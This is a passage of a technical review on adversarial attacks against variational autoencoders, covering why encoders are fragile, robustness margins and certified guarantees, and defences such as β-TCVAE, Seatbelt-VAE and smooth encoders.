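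Willetts and colleagues conclude that noise smooths both the encoder and the decoder, so that similar images get similar codes and similar codes get similar reconstructions. The mathematics supports this for the decoder, but much less for the encoder.

### What the noise leaves free

The model adds noise to μ(x) after the encoder has computed it. With a one-dimensional code and a decoder whose slope at μ(x) is s, the average squared error over the noise is approximately

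( x − g(μ(x)) )² + σ²s².

With σ = 0.2, a decoder slope of 10 adds 4 to the error, and a slope of 1 adds only 0.04. The noise therefore penalises a steep decoder, but the added error doesn't depend on the encoder's slope.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, carry out this averaging in general. They assume a decoder distribution with variance 1 and choose the best noise for each image. If β is the weight on the KL term, with β = 1 for an ordinary VAE, training approximately minimises

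½‖x − g(μ(x))‖² + (β/2)‖μ(x)‖² + (β/2) log det( I + J_gᵀJ_g / β ).

The approximation is most reliable for small β, and in experiments on MNIST it stayed close to the true objective over a fairly wide range. The last term penalises a steep decoder, but the penalty grows only logarithmically with the slope, because training can shrink σ wherever the decoder is steep. In one dimension with β = 1, the best σ for a slope of 10 is about 0.1, and raising the slope from 10 to 100 adds just 2.3 to the objective.

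The ELBO depends on the encoder only through its values at the training images. In the two-pixel model, noise would remove the danger, because z₂ carries no information about the training images and the best decoder ignores it. But suppose the encoder computes z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 4x₂, and the decoder outputs 2z₁ as the first pixel and 0 as the second. Every training image has x₂ = 0, so replacing the 4 with 0 or 400 would change neither its code nor the ELBO. Yet a change of 0.1 in x₂ moves the first output pixel by 0.8, and the output then looks like an ordinary training image that doesn't match the input.

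Camuto and colleagues appear to contradict this. They use a version of the formula whose middle term is ‖J_μ(x) x‖², and infer that a larger β penalises the encoder's Jacobian. However, J_μ(x) x measures only how the encoder responds to changes along the direction of the image itself, which is one of 784 directions for an MNIST digit. In the two-pixel model it equals 0.5x₁, whatever the coefficient of x₂. They did find on MNIST that the norm of the whole Jacobian fell as β rose, so training does flatten the encoder in practice, but the formula doesn't explain why this should happen in directions where the data never vary. One possibility is that the network handles all directions with the same weights.

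A smoother decoder can require a steeper encoder. If the decoder's Lipschitz constant is a, and the model accurately reconstructs two images that are 10 apart, the encoder must place their codes at least 10/a apart. Halving a from 2 to 1 raises that minimum from 5 to 10.

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, tested the lookup-table idea on a VAE small enough to draw as a grid. Its inputs and codes each come from a finite set arranged in a circle. The encoder has a separate adjustable location and spread for each input, and the decoder has a separate adjustable location for each code. This imitates a network flexible enough to learn any mapping. They trained the model by maximising the ELBO on a sample of data.

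The trained decoder was smooth, so neighbouring codes gave similar outputs. This is a little surprising, since shuffling the codes would leave the probability of the data unchanged. Cemgil and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the encoder's single-peaked distributions, which fits the argument about noise. The encoder was not smooth at all, because an input that never occurs in the sample contributes nothing to the ELBO, and its code stays wherever the random initialisation put it.

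The example exaggerates the problem. A real encoder shares its weights across all inputs, and VAEs couldn't reconstruct test images if the encoder's behaviour between training images were completely arbitrary. But a perturbed image isn't a typical test image, because the attacker chooses a direction in which natural images may hardly vary. Cemgil and colleagues attribute the fragility of VAEs mostly to the encoder.

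### One image, many codes

In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) measured how far an attacker can move a code. They first used a VAE with a two-dimensional code, which they could plot. They perturbed a single reference image in a different way for each of several targets, and the encoder mapped the perturbed copies to very different regions of the latent space.

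Their targeted attack uses a perturbation of norm at most 1 to minimise a symmetric KL divergence, the average of the divergences in the two directions. Their untargeted attack maximises ‖J_μ d‖², the squared shift of the encoder's mean under a linear approximation. They scored the results with Ω, the symmetric KL divergence between the codes of the reference and the attacked image, and with the image-similarity score MSSSIM.

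Convolutional VAEs with 128-dimensional codes were tested on Fashion-MNIST with 500 targeted attacks, using 50 reference images and 10 targets. As β rose, Ω fell, which suggests a more robust encoder, and the perturbed inputs did not become more distorted. Yet even at large β, the attacked reconstructions looked more like the target's reconstruction than the reference's.

Part of the fall in Ω comes from a change of scale. The average KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussians and the prior was 15.1 at β = 1 and 3.9 at β = 10. As the Gaussians approach the same prior, they also approach one another, so Ω shrinks even between unrelated images. When encodings are close together, a small shift in latent space can still change the reconstruction to a different image. Lu and Chen's results on the related β-TCVAE are consistent with this, since its decoder became easier to attack directly at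 high β.

Kuzina and colleagues also attacked a published NVAE trained on CelebA, using 15 reference images and 3 targets. They matched only the top few levels of NVAE's latent codes to the target's because they assumed the lower levels hold fine detail.

| Measure | Top level only | Top 2 levels | Top 4 levels | Top 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the code (Ω) | 270 | 281 | 328 | 803 |
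| Attacked input's similarity to the reference | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction's similarity to the target's | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Reconstruction's similarity to the reference's | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

With one to four levels, a nearly unchanged input produced a reconstruction with the target's general features, such as the angle of the face, the hairstyle and the smile. With eight levels, the code moved furthest as measured by Ω, but the output stayed slightly closer to the reference's reconstruction than to the target's. Some of the increase in Ω may come from adding up more levels. Even so, the distance the code moves doesn't predict the damage well unless one also knows the decoder's gain in that direction.

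These attacks also show that gaps are not a full explanation. A targeted attack that works perfectly moves the code to where the target's own code lies, a region the decoder handles well, so the decoder correctly decodes the wrong code. Gaps better explain outputs that resemble no image at all, like many of those that Kos and colleagues got from their classifier attack.

### The direction of greatest stretch

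Khan and Storkey's *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* turns the encoder's gain into a prediction about which way an attacker should push. Under a small perturbation d, a code drawn with noise η moves by approximately J_μ d + η · (J_σ d), where J_σ is the Jacobian of the encoder's standard deviation. The noise has mean 0 and variance 1, so the cross terms vanish when one averages the squared length of this shift:

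average squared shift = dᵀ G d, with G = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ.

The matrix G, called the pullback metric, measures the distance between images by how far apart their codes are rather than by how much their pixels differ. Among all perturbations d of a given ℓ2 norm, dᵀ G d is largest when d points along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix rescales without turning, and its eigenvalue here is the square of the encoder's gain in that direction. In the first two-pixel model, with constant σ, the eigenvalues are 0.25 and 16, and the predicted attack changes only x₂.

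Kuzina and colleagues' untargeted attack has the same objective without the J_σ term, so its exact solution is the top eigenvector of J_μᵀJ_μ, with either sign. But they got different perturbations from different starting points, so they ran six attacks per image. Either the search had not finished, or several directions were almost equally good.

Khan and Storkey tried a single step along the top eigenvector on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. The changes to the input were hard to see, but the reconstructions clearly differed from the originals. The larger of two step sizes did more damage. They did not compare this single step with an iterative attack, so the results show that the predicted direction is harmful, but not that it is the worst available. The prediction is also local, and the work on GRILL suggests that a direction with little effect near the input can do great damage farther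 from it.

They then trained 50 VAEs on each of the two simpler datasets, with β between 0.01 and 10. The largest eigenvalue fell as β rose, so the encoder was less sensitive to changes in the input direction that affects it most. Two of their other measurements are harder to interpret.

The first is a comparison of reconstruction error at equal step sizes. Low-β models had much larger errors, but they also received larger perturbations, because the method multiplies the step size by the eigenvalue. With a step size of 0.5, a model whose top eigenvalue is 16 receives a perturbation of norm 8, and a model whose top eigenvalue is 1 receives one of norm 0.5. The comparison therefore exaggerates the benefit of a high β.

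The second is a score they call von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ log λ over the eigenvalues λ. They read a lower value as a sign that the encoder treats all directions more equally. But the usual entropy, with eigenvalues scaled to sum to 1, is highest when all are equal. Without that scaling, the score can fall just because the eigenvalues shrink. For example, two eigenvalues of 0.3 give 0.72 and two of 0.03 give 0.21, though the directions are equal in both cases. The fall in this score is therefore not good evidence that the preferred direction disappeared.

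The main experiments treat all shifts in the code as equally important, whatever their effect on the decoder's output. In a supplement, Khan and Storkey account for the decoder by inserting its metric, J_gᵀJ_g, between the encoder's Jacobians. For the first two-pixel model, this gives eigenvalues of 1 and 64, the squares of the combined gains of 1 and 8. With the decoder that shrinks z₂, both eigenvalues are 1, so the apparent vulnerability disappears. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvalue was larger with the decoder included, and it again fell as β rose. This fall is stronger evidence than the encoder-only result, because squeezing the latent space cannot lower the combined gain if the decoder expands it again.

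### Telling the explanations apart

In all of these accounts, the effect of a shift in the mean depends on its size relative to the standard deviation σ of the encoder's noise. If a perturbation moves the mean by 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the code lands five standard deviations away, where the decoder's training on the original image gives no protection. If σ is 1, the same shift is half a standard deviation, and the decoder has already learned to give similar outputs for codes that far apart. All of the accounts also imply that raising β should help, until reconstructions become poor.

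Camuto and colleagues found that as β rises, the encoder's noise grows and its Jacobian shrinks, so either change could explain why a model resists attack at β = 10. They came closer to isolating the noise by training MNIST models with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to σ(x). The larger the constant, the larger the perturbation needed to push half of the reconstructions a distance of more than 4 from the original reconstruction. But each model also learned a new encoder, whose Jacobian may have changed too. They also tried penalising the Jacobian directly, but dropped that experiment because it made the models worse at generating data, so the comparison was no longer fair.

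A cleaner experiment would freeze the encoder's mean, increase the noise and retrain only the decoder. If attacks then did less damage, the decoder's smoothness would be the reason. A second experiment could test the encoder's contribution by freezing the decoder and making the encoder less sensitive to small changes around the training images. Cemgil and colleagues' regularizer comes close to this, because its extra term doesn't affect the decoder's gradient.

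Testing the gap explanation requires a different measurement, the probability of the attacked codes under the aggregate posterior. Khan and Storkey cite later work by Kuzina and colleagues as showing that attacks move codes into low-density regions. This may hold mainly for untargeted attacks, while targeted attacks end among the codes of real images. If so, filling the gaps would stop the decoder from producing nonsense but would not stop an attacker from substituting one face for another.

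## What can be guaranteed about an output that is random and continuous?

A robustness guarantee for a classifier is that no perturbation smaller than some radius changes the label. This is possible because the output is one of a few classes, so it can stay exactly the same when the input changes slightly. A VAE's output is continuous and random, so a guarantee has to bound the probability that the reconstruction moves further than a given distance.

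A guarantee also has to specify how to measure the distance between two images. Kumar and Goldstein (2021) note in *Center Smoothing* that the goal of robustness is not obvious for outputs such as images or text, and that different tasks call for different distances. Total variation distance, for example, ignores a uniform change in brightness, while a perceptual distance compares features that another neural network extracts from the images. Work on VAEs has mostly used the ℓ2 norm. Barrett and colleagues chose it because earlier theoretical work used it and because it matches the log-probability of a Gaussian decoder.

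### The noise floor

Suppose someone encodes the same image x twice and draws two independent codes, z₁ and z₂. The means cancel in the difference z₁ − z₂, and each coordinate of the difference has variance 2σⱼ². The expected squared distance is therefore

E‖z₁ − z₂‖² = 2‖σ(x)‖².

A variational autoencoder samples its code at random, so encoding the same input twice gives two different codes, which the decoder usually maps to different reconstructions. If the distance between these reconstructions exceeds the tolerance r, the guarantee fails even without an attacker.

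For example, if a code has ten coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the decoder multiplies every distance by 5, then the expected squared distance is 0.2 between two codes of the same image and 5 between their reconstructions. The reconstructions are therefore typically about 2.2 apart. They fall within the tolerance r about 0.4% of the time when r = 1 and about 95% of the time when r = 3. For more than half of the pairs to be within the tolerance, r must be above 2.16.

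The floor is lower when only one of the two images is random. Camuto and colleagues measure distances from g(μ(x)), the decoder's output for the mean code, so there is only one random draw and the expected squared distance between the codes is ‖σ(x)‖². In the example, any r above 1.53 is then enough. For the same model, with no attack, a tolerance of 2 would pass this test but fail the test with two random reconstructions.

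Camuto and colleagues also derive a minimum for r, requiring r² to exceed twice the average squared distance between a random reconstruction and g(μ(x)). They call this condition necessary, but their proof shows that it is sufficient, because it uses Markov's inequality, which implies that a non-negative quantity exceeds twice its average at most half the time. In the example, the condition requires an r above 2.24, although 1.53 would be enough. In their experiments, the smallest workable r rose with β and with the size of a constant added to σ(x), as one would expect from noisier codes.

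The floor disappears if the user decodes the mean instead of a random code, as Kos and colleagues did in their main experiments. Barrett and colleagues assume that the model still samples its codes after training, so their guarantees do not directly cover decoding the mean.

### (r, p)-robustness and the robustness margin

Let z be a code drawn for x, and z′ an independent code drawn for x + d. A VAE is (r, p)-robust to the perturbation d at the input x if

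P( ‖g(z′) − g(z)‖₂ ≤ r ) > p.

Camuto and colleagues introduced the idea with g(μ(x)) in place of g(z) and p = 0.5, so that a reconstruction only had to be more likely than not to stay within r. They mention that other thresholds are possible, and Barrett and colleagues keep the threshold general. A smaller r or a larger p makes the requirement stricter.

The robustness margin R(x) is the largest radius such that the VAE is (r, p)-robust to every perturbation with a smaller norm. It corresponds to the classifier's radius, but it depends on r and p as well as on the model and the image. Averaging R(x) over the data gives a single score for the model.

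How strong a guarantee such a margin gives depends on r and p. In several MNIST experiments, Camuto and colleagues used r = 4, the ℓ2 size of a change that turns sixteen black pixels white. Barrett and colleagues used r = 8, which corresponds to sixty-four pixels. With p = 0.5, almost half of the reconstructions may be further away than r, and the definition does not limit how far.

The probability also applies to one reconstruction at a time. If p is 0.9 and a system processes the same perturbed image ten times, the chance that at least one reconstruction falls outside the tolerance can be as high as 65%.

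Finally, (r, p)-robustness compares reconstructions with each other, not with the input. A decoder that ignored its code and always produced the same grey square would have an infinite margin for any r and p, so the margin is informative only alongside a measure of how well the model reconstructs clean images.

### An approximate margin

Camuto and colleagues derived a formula that estimates the margin from quantities one can compute for a trained VAE. Let P₀ be the probability that a reconstruction of the unperturbed image lies within r of g(μ(x)), and assume that P₀ is above 0.5. For p = 0.5, the margin is then at least approximately

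σ_min · Φ⁻¹(P₀) / ‖J_μ(x)‖_F.

Here σ_min is the smallest coordinate of σ(x), and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. The Frobenius norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian.

The derivation starts in latent space, where an attack shifts the Gaussian of codes and can move probability from codes that decode acceptably to codes that don't. Because the Gaussian is spread out, a small enough shift leaves most of its probability where it was, so it cannot lower P₀ to 0.5.

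The probability drops fastest for a worst-case decoder, in which a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction with the least noise separates the acceptable codes from the others. Camuto and colleagues justify this choice with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. A shift of length s straight towards the boundary lowers the probability from P₀ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(P₀) − s/σ_min), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability reaches 0.5 when s = σ_min Φ⁻¹(P₀).

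The last step converts the shift in the code into a change in the pixels. To first order, a perturbation d moves the mean by J_μ d, whose length is at most ‖J_μ‖_F ‖d‖₂. Dividing s by the Frobenius norm gives the formula.

With σ_min = 0.2, P₀ = 0.9 and a Frobenius norm of 0.5, the code can shift by 0.256 and the estimated margin is 0.51. The same argument holds for a general p, with Φ⁻¹(P₀) − Φ⁻¹(p) in place of Φ⁻¹(P₀). Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 in this example reduces the margin to 0.18.

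Two approximations prevent the result from being a certificate. One is the assumption that a perturbation changes the encoder's mean but not σ(x). Camuto and colleagues support this with their finding that most of the damage from attacks came from changes in the mean. They add that one can usually fix σ at a constant without much loss of performance, which would make the assumption exact.

The other is the linear approximation of the encoder. It is exact for networks with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, as long as the perturbation stays within the region where the network is linear. But the formula doesn't account for the size of that region. It would give a large margin to an encoder that is flat at x but steep nearby, even though the true margin is small.

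### Does more noise widen the margin?

Since σ_min appears in the numerator, Camuto and colleagues conclude that a noisier encoder has a larger margin, as long as the noise doesn't lower P₀ too much. They expect the effect on P₀ to be minor when σ is small, but even then the drop in P₀ can cancel the benefit. This happens in a one-dimensional example where the encoder and decoder both have slope 1, and r = 1.

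| Encoder noise σ | P₀ | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.495 | none |

Adding noise to this fixed model only reduces the margin. If noise helps in practice, it probably helps during training by making the decoder flatter. Camuto and colleagues found larger margins when they added a constant to σ(x), which fits this explanation because they trained each of those models from scratch.

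For five trained networks and 25 images, the formula's margins were almost linearly related to margins estimated by attack. They were fairly close to the estimates even when the attack could also change σ(x). Images with larger estimated margins also lost less likelihood under attack, meaning that the original image remained more probable given the attacked code. That result is weaker support than it seems, because the estimated margins and the likelihood losses came from the same maximum damage attack, and both would have looked too favourable if it had missed harmful perturbations.

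Estimated margins on MNIST rose with β, and the formula's values rose with β on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. For the formula, however, Camuto and colleagues chose r so that P₀ was 0.9. High-β models are noisier and need a larger r to reach 0.9, so this comparison gives them a looser tolerance. It shows that the ratio of σ_min to the Jacobian's norm grows with β, but not that the margin grows at a fixed r. At a fixed r, a large enough β must leave no margin, because the reconstructions become too poor or too variable to meet that tolerance even without an attack.

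### Three forms of guarantee

Researchers have since proved guarantees of three forms. Barrett and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to prove lower bounds on the (r, p)-robustness margin. Xu and colleagues bound the reconstruction error. For each perturbed input, they take the smallest threshold that the error stays below with probability at least 1 − δ, then bound the largest such threshold over all perturbations within the budget. Their results use δ = 0.05, so the threshold is the 95th percentile of the error.

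Kumar and Goldstein avoid a random output as far as they can by running a model on many noisy copies of the input and returning one central output. Their certificate bounds how far an attacker can move that output.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Where the probability comes from | Perturbation budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| (r, p)-robustness, Barrett and colleagues | ℓ2 distance between the reconstructions of x + d and x | The encoder's noise | ℓ2 |
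| Error quantile, Xu and colleagues | Error of the attacked reconstruction, measured against the clean input | The encoder's noise | ℓ∞ in the image experiments |
| Smoothed output, Kumar and Goldstein | Change in the central output, in a chosen distance | The samples used to compute the output and the certificate | ℓ2 |

The probabilities in error quantiles and in Kumar and Goldstein's certificates mean different things. An error quantile with δ = 0.05 allows up to 5% of the reconstructions of an attacked image to exceed the threshold. The certificates hold with probability 99%, and the remaining 1% is the chance that unlucky sampling made the certificate wrong, not the fraction of outputs that may be bad.

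The triangle inequality connects the first two forms. If a clean reconstruction lies within e of the clean input, and the attacked reconstruction lies within r of the clean one, then the attacked reconstruction lies within e + r of the clean input. Conversely, if each reconstruction, attacked or not, lies within t of the clean input with probability at least 0.95, then two independent reconstructions lie within 2t of each other with probability at least 0.90. The error quantile can also be used to detect the decoder that always outputs a grey square, because its error is large on most images.

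### What attacks and proofs can establish

A successful attack bounds the margin R(x) from above. If a perturbation of norm 2 breaks (r, p)-robustness, R(x) is at most 2. A proof bounds it from below, so a proved margin of 0.6 for the same image would place R(x) between 0.6 and 2. If another attack, limited to norm 1.5, fails, this interval stays the same. The failure suggests that the margin may be at least 1.5, but a better search might still find a harmful perturbation within that limit.

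Barrett and colleagues note that a failed attack would prove robustness only with a flawless optimization and unlimited samples from the encoder. Real attacks have neither. Even calling an attack successful requires estimating the probability that a reconstruction lies within r. If 40 of 100 attacked reconstructions do, the true probability is probably below 0.5, since a true value of 0.5 would give 40 or fewer only about 3% of the time. A count of 48 would be only weak evidence that the probability is below 0.5.

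The usual way to estimate a margin is to start with a large budget and run several maximum damage attacks from random starting points. If any attack succeeds, the budget comes down by a small step and the attacks start again. The estimate is the first budget at which all the attacks fail. Camuto and colleagues started at a norm of 10 and used five restarts. Weak attacks make the estimate too high, and if they are so weak that they all fail at the starting budget, the procedure returns that budget as the margin.

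Estimated margins can still reveal errors in a proof, because a correct proved margin cannot exceed the norm of any successful attack. Barrett and colleagues compared the two kinds of margin on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and every estimated margin was larger than the proved one. The proved margins were often much smaller, which could mean that the proofs are loose, the attacks are weak, or both.

For reconstruction error, the bounds are reversed, so an attack gives a lower bound on the worst error and a proof gives an upper bound. Xu and colleagues report both for MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The figures below are mean squared errors averaged over the test set, using the stronger of the two attacks they tried.

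| Model | Error under attack | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| VAE trained with their certified method | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |

The standard VAE's worst-case error could lie within a wide range, but even the low end of that range is almost ten times the certified model's upper bound. The certified model is therefore more robust at this attack budget, and no stronger attack within that budget could reverse the ranking.

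## Which training methods make attacks harder without a proof?

Several defences make a VAE harder to attack but do not prove any limit on the damage. The evidence for them is that attacks fail or do less harm than they do to a plain VAE. This evidence is less convincing if the attacks were weak or did not take the defence into account. Even a defence that helps a lot can leave a model that attackers usually defeat.

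### Heavier penalties on the code

The simplest defence is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the training objective by a weight β above 1. The higher weight makes the codes noisier, and Camuto and colleagues found that it raised estimated robustness margins on MNIST. It also makes reconstructions worse, because accuracy counts for less in the objective. Willetts and colleagues considered this loss of quality too great and looked for a narrower penalty.

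Averaged over the training set, the KL term is a sum of three parts:

average KL( q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) ) = I(x; z) + TC + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ N(0, 1) ).

Here q(z) is the aggregate posterior and q(zⱼ) is its distribution for coordinate j alone. I(x; z), the mutual information, measures how much the code reveals about the image. TC, the total correlation, is KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ), which measures how far the latent coordinates are from being independent across the dataset. A β-VAE multiplies all three parts, including the information that the decoder needs. The β-TCVAE puts the extra weight only on the total correlation:

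maximise ELBO − (β − 1) TC.

Willetts and colleagues argue that penalizing dependence between coordinates makes attacks harder because it leads to noisier codes. The penalty itself doesn't refer to the slope of the encoder or decoder, but adding noise can lower the total correlation. For example, suppose two coordinates of the encoder's mean are jointly Gaussian over the dataset, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. Their total correlation is 0.83. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each lowers the correlation to 0.72 and the total correlation to 0.37. On CelebA with β = 10, the noise of the β-VAE levelled off while that of the β-TCVAE kept growing.

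Earlier researchers had introduced the penalty to make latent coordinates interpretable, or "disentangled", but Willetts and colleagues found that the gains in robustness generally came without any noticeable gain in disentanglement. The penalty also has a practical drawback: training needs large batches to estimate the total correlation accurately, because it depends on the whole dataset.

Willetts and colleagues ran the latent-space attack on dSprites (simple two-dimensional shapes) and on the rendered images in Chairs and 3D Faces. For each size of latent code, from 4 to 128 numbers, they attacked 20 images with 50 values of the distortion weight λ. They scored each attack by the final value of the attacker's loss, which is high when the attacker can't match the target's Gaussian with only a small distortion. On all three datasets, the loss was much higher for β above 1 than for a plain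 VAE.

In many cases the attacker's loss fell again once β became too large. Willetts and colleagues point out that a large β puts little weight on reconstructing well. If the codes carry little information about the image, the encoder maps every image to a similar Gaussian, so the attacker starts close to any target.

An independent test gave a less favourable result. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak trained both kinds of model with β = 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust value for each. Their untargeted attack maximised the symmetric KL divergence between the codes of the original and perturbed images, under an ℓ∞ limit, using 50 gradient steps and ten starting points for each of 50 images. The table gives the similarity (MSSSIM) between the clean and attacked reconstructions, where 1 means no damage, and the reconstruction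 error without an attack.

| Model | MNIST: budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Clean error | Fashion-MNIST: budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 579 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 814 |
| β-VAE | 0.75 | 0.50 | 824 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 1,021 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.70 | 0.46 | 828 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 980 |

The penalties helped on MNIST, mainly at the larger budget, but did slightly worse than using no penalty on Fashion-MNIST. They raised the clean error by 20 to 43%. When Kuzina and colleagues instead attacked a linear classifier that took the codes as input, with a budget of 0.1, its accuracy on MNIST was 8% for the plain VAE, 11% for the β-VAE and 5% for the β-TCVAE, compared with about 10% for guessing.

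Willetts and colleagues tested whether an attacker could produce a chosen image, while Kuzina and colleagues tested whether an attacker could ruin the output, so their results don't strictly conflict. As the Jackman example showed, a β-TCVAE can prevent the first without preventing the second.

### The Seatbelt-VAE

Willetts and colleagues then looked for a model as robust as the β-TCVAE but more accurate at reconstruction. Hierarchical VAEs were a natural candidate because their several layers of latent codes form a richer representation, which improves reconstruction. In the simplest version, the layers form a chain. The model draws the top code z^L from the prior, draws each lower code from a Gaussian that depends on the code above it, and produces the image from the bottom code z¹ alone.

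Penalising the total correlation in such a chain did not give the robustness seen in single-layer models. Willetts and colleagues suggest this is because the reconstruction depends only on z¹. An attacker who controls z¹ therefore controls the output, regardless of the layers above.

Their Seatbelt-VAE changes the last step, so that the decoder receives the codes of all L layers. The penalty applies to the top layer:

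maximise ELBO − (β − 1) KL( q(z^L) ‖ Πⱼ q(z^L_j) ).

When the decoder receives every layer, the regularised top layer can affect the output directly, and an attacker may have to control several layers at once. With only one layer (L = 1), the model is an ordinary β-TCVAE. The explanation for the chain's failure is a conjecture, and giving the decoder every layer doesn't force it to use them all. But Willetts and colleagues found that attacking all the layers together worked better than attacking only the top or bottom one, which is consistent with several layers mattering.

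They therefore adapted the attack to the defence by summing the divergences of all the layers. They also ran an output attack and a latent attack that replaced the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. They ran 500 attacks of each kind on each trained model, using 10 image pairs and 50 values of λ per pair. The output attack was important because DRAW had looked nearly immune until researchers tried one.

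Models with the penalty resisted all three attacks better than plain VAEs, and four-layer Seatbelt-VAEs resisted them better than single-layer models. On dSprites, attacks that aimed only to rotate a heart were least successful against a two-layer Seatbelt-VAE. On Chairs and 3D Faces, raising β to its largest values multiplied the attacker's loss on the Seatbelt-VAE by about ten million.

That factor overstates the gain. The attacker's loss is mostly a sum of KL divergences, which grow very quickly when Gaussians are narrow. A second measure, the negative log-probability of the target image given the attacked code, only doubled. If the decoder's distribution is Gaussian and the constant term is small, the attacked output ended about 40% further from the target.

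A large β degraded reconstructions less in the Seatbelt-VAE than in the β-TCVAE. On CelebA, a four-layer Seatbelt-VAE with β = 20 kept facial details that the β-TCVAE lost. Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the codes and convolutional classifiers on the reconstructions. They then set λ = 1 and attacked the VAE using a target image from a different class. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy before and after the attack.

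| What the classifier reads | Plain VAE | β-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, SVHN | 72% → 15% | 69% → 46% | 78% → 57% |
| Codes, CIFAR10 | 57% → 16% | 49% → 26% | 48% → 39% |
| Reconstructions, SVHN | 67% → 13% | 64% → 36% | 67% → 41% |
| Reconstructions, CIFAR10 | 44% → 7% | 42% → 32% | 41% → 34% |

The Seatbelt-VAE has the highest accuracy under attack in every row, although on CIFAR10 its codes are less useful than the plain VAE's when there is no attack. These figures probably overstate every model's robustness, because the attacker tried to imitate another image's code rather than fool the classifier. Direct attacks on classifiers did far more damage to the single-layer models that Kuzina and colleagues tested. All of the attacks on the Seatbelt-VAE also aimed for a particular result, so they don't show how easily an attacker could ruin its output without such a target.

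Depth alone is not a defence, as the successful attacks on NVAE in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* showed.

### Training the encoder to agree with itself

The ELBO doesn't control how the encoder treats inputs outside the training set. Cemgil and colleagues responded to this with smooth encoders, which add a perturbed copy of each training image. At every training step, the method searches for the perturbation d, within a budget, that moves the encoder's Gaussian furthest, and then penalises the distance it moved. The loss for one image is

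‖x − g(z)‖² / 2v + ½ ( ‖μ(x)‖² + ‖σ(x)‖² + ‖μ(x + d)‖² + ‖σ(x + d)‖² ) + W,

where v is the variance of the decoder's distribution and W is a Wasserstein distance between the Gaussians for x and x + d. W includes an entropy term that stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero, and a weight γ sets how strongly the loss pulls the two codes together.

Without the entropy term, the squared Wasserstein distance between two diagonal Gaussians is ‖μ − m‖² + ‖σ − s‖². If their means are 2 apart and their widths are equal, the squared distance is 4 at any width, whereas the KL divergence falls as the Gaussians widen. The entropy term in W rewards wider Gaussians, but the loss also penalises large standard deviations.

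The perturbed copy never reaches the decoder, so the decoder's objective is the same as in an ordinary VAE, and the full objective is still a lower bound on log p(x). *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) describes a similar method that penalises the worst-case KL divergence between the two Gaussians. Unlike the β-VAE, which uses a large β, this method uses a small one because a heavy KL term seemed to limit what the code could express.

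Searching for a perturbation at every step is expensive. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, avoid the search by letting the VAE generate its own extra data. They observed that if one repeatedly encodes and decodes an image with an ordinary VAE, the image drifts, so the encoder doesn't reliably recover the code that produced a given output. Their method, AVAE, decodes a training image's code z into a new image x̃, encodes that to get z′, and penalises the mismatch:

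‖z′ − κz‖² / 2(1 − κ²),

where the constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the codes must agree. (They write it as ρ.) With κ = 0.975, a coordinate that lands 0.5 away from κz costs about 2.5, and with κ = 0.5 it costs only about 0.17. Another term rewards entropy in the encoder's Gaussian for x̃. The gradient of these extra terms changes only the encoder. A variant called AVAE-SS starts from a trained VAE, freezes the decoder, and retrains the encoder on generated images alone, without the original data.

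Agreement between the encoder and decoder doesn't guarantee robustness, and Cemgil and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. In the two-pixel model, the encoder computes z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 4x₂ and the decoder outputs 2z₁ and 0. Encoding the decoder's output gives 0.5 · 2z₁ = z₁, so the two networks agree perfectly, yet a change of 0.1 in x₂ still moves the first output pixel by 0.8. The extra images are all ones the decoder can output, but an attacker can use images it can't. Adding pixel noise to the generated images would help, because the coefficient of 4 would amplify the noise and increase the penalty.

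### How well the retrained encoders did

For both methods, Cemgil and colleagues froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on its mean codes, and attacked the classifier under an ℓ∞ limit. The attacker could compute gradients through both the encoder and the classifier, so no part of the defence was hidden. The table gives accuracy on ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST with artificially coloured digits. FID measures image quality, and lower is better.

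| Model | Digit, no attack | Digit, 0.1 | Digit, 0.2 | Colour, 0.2 | Training time | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1× | 12.4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 21.8% | 4× | 13.0 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 99.9% | 4× | 11.7 |
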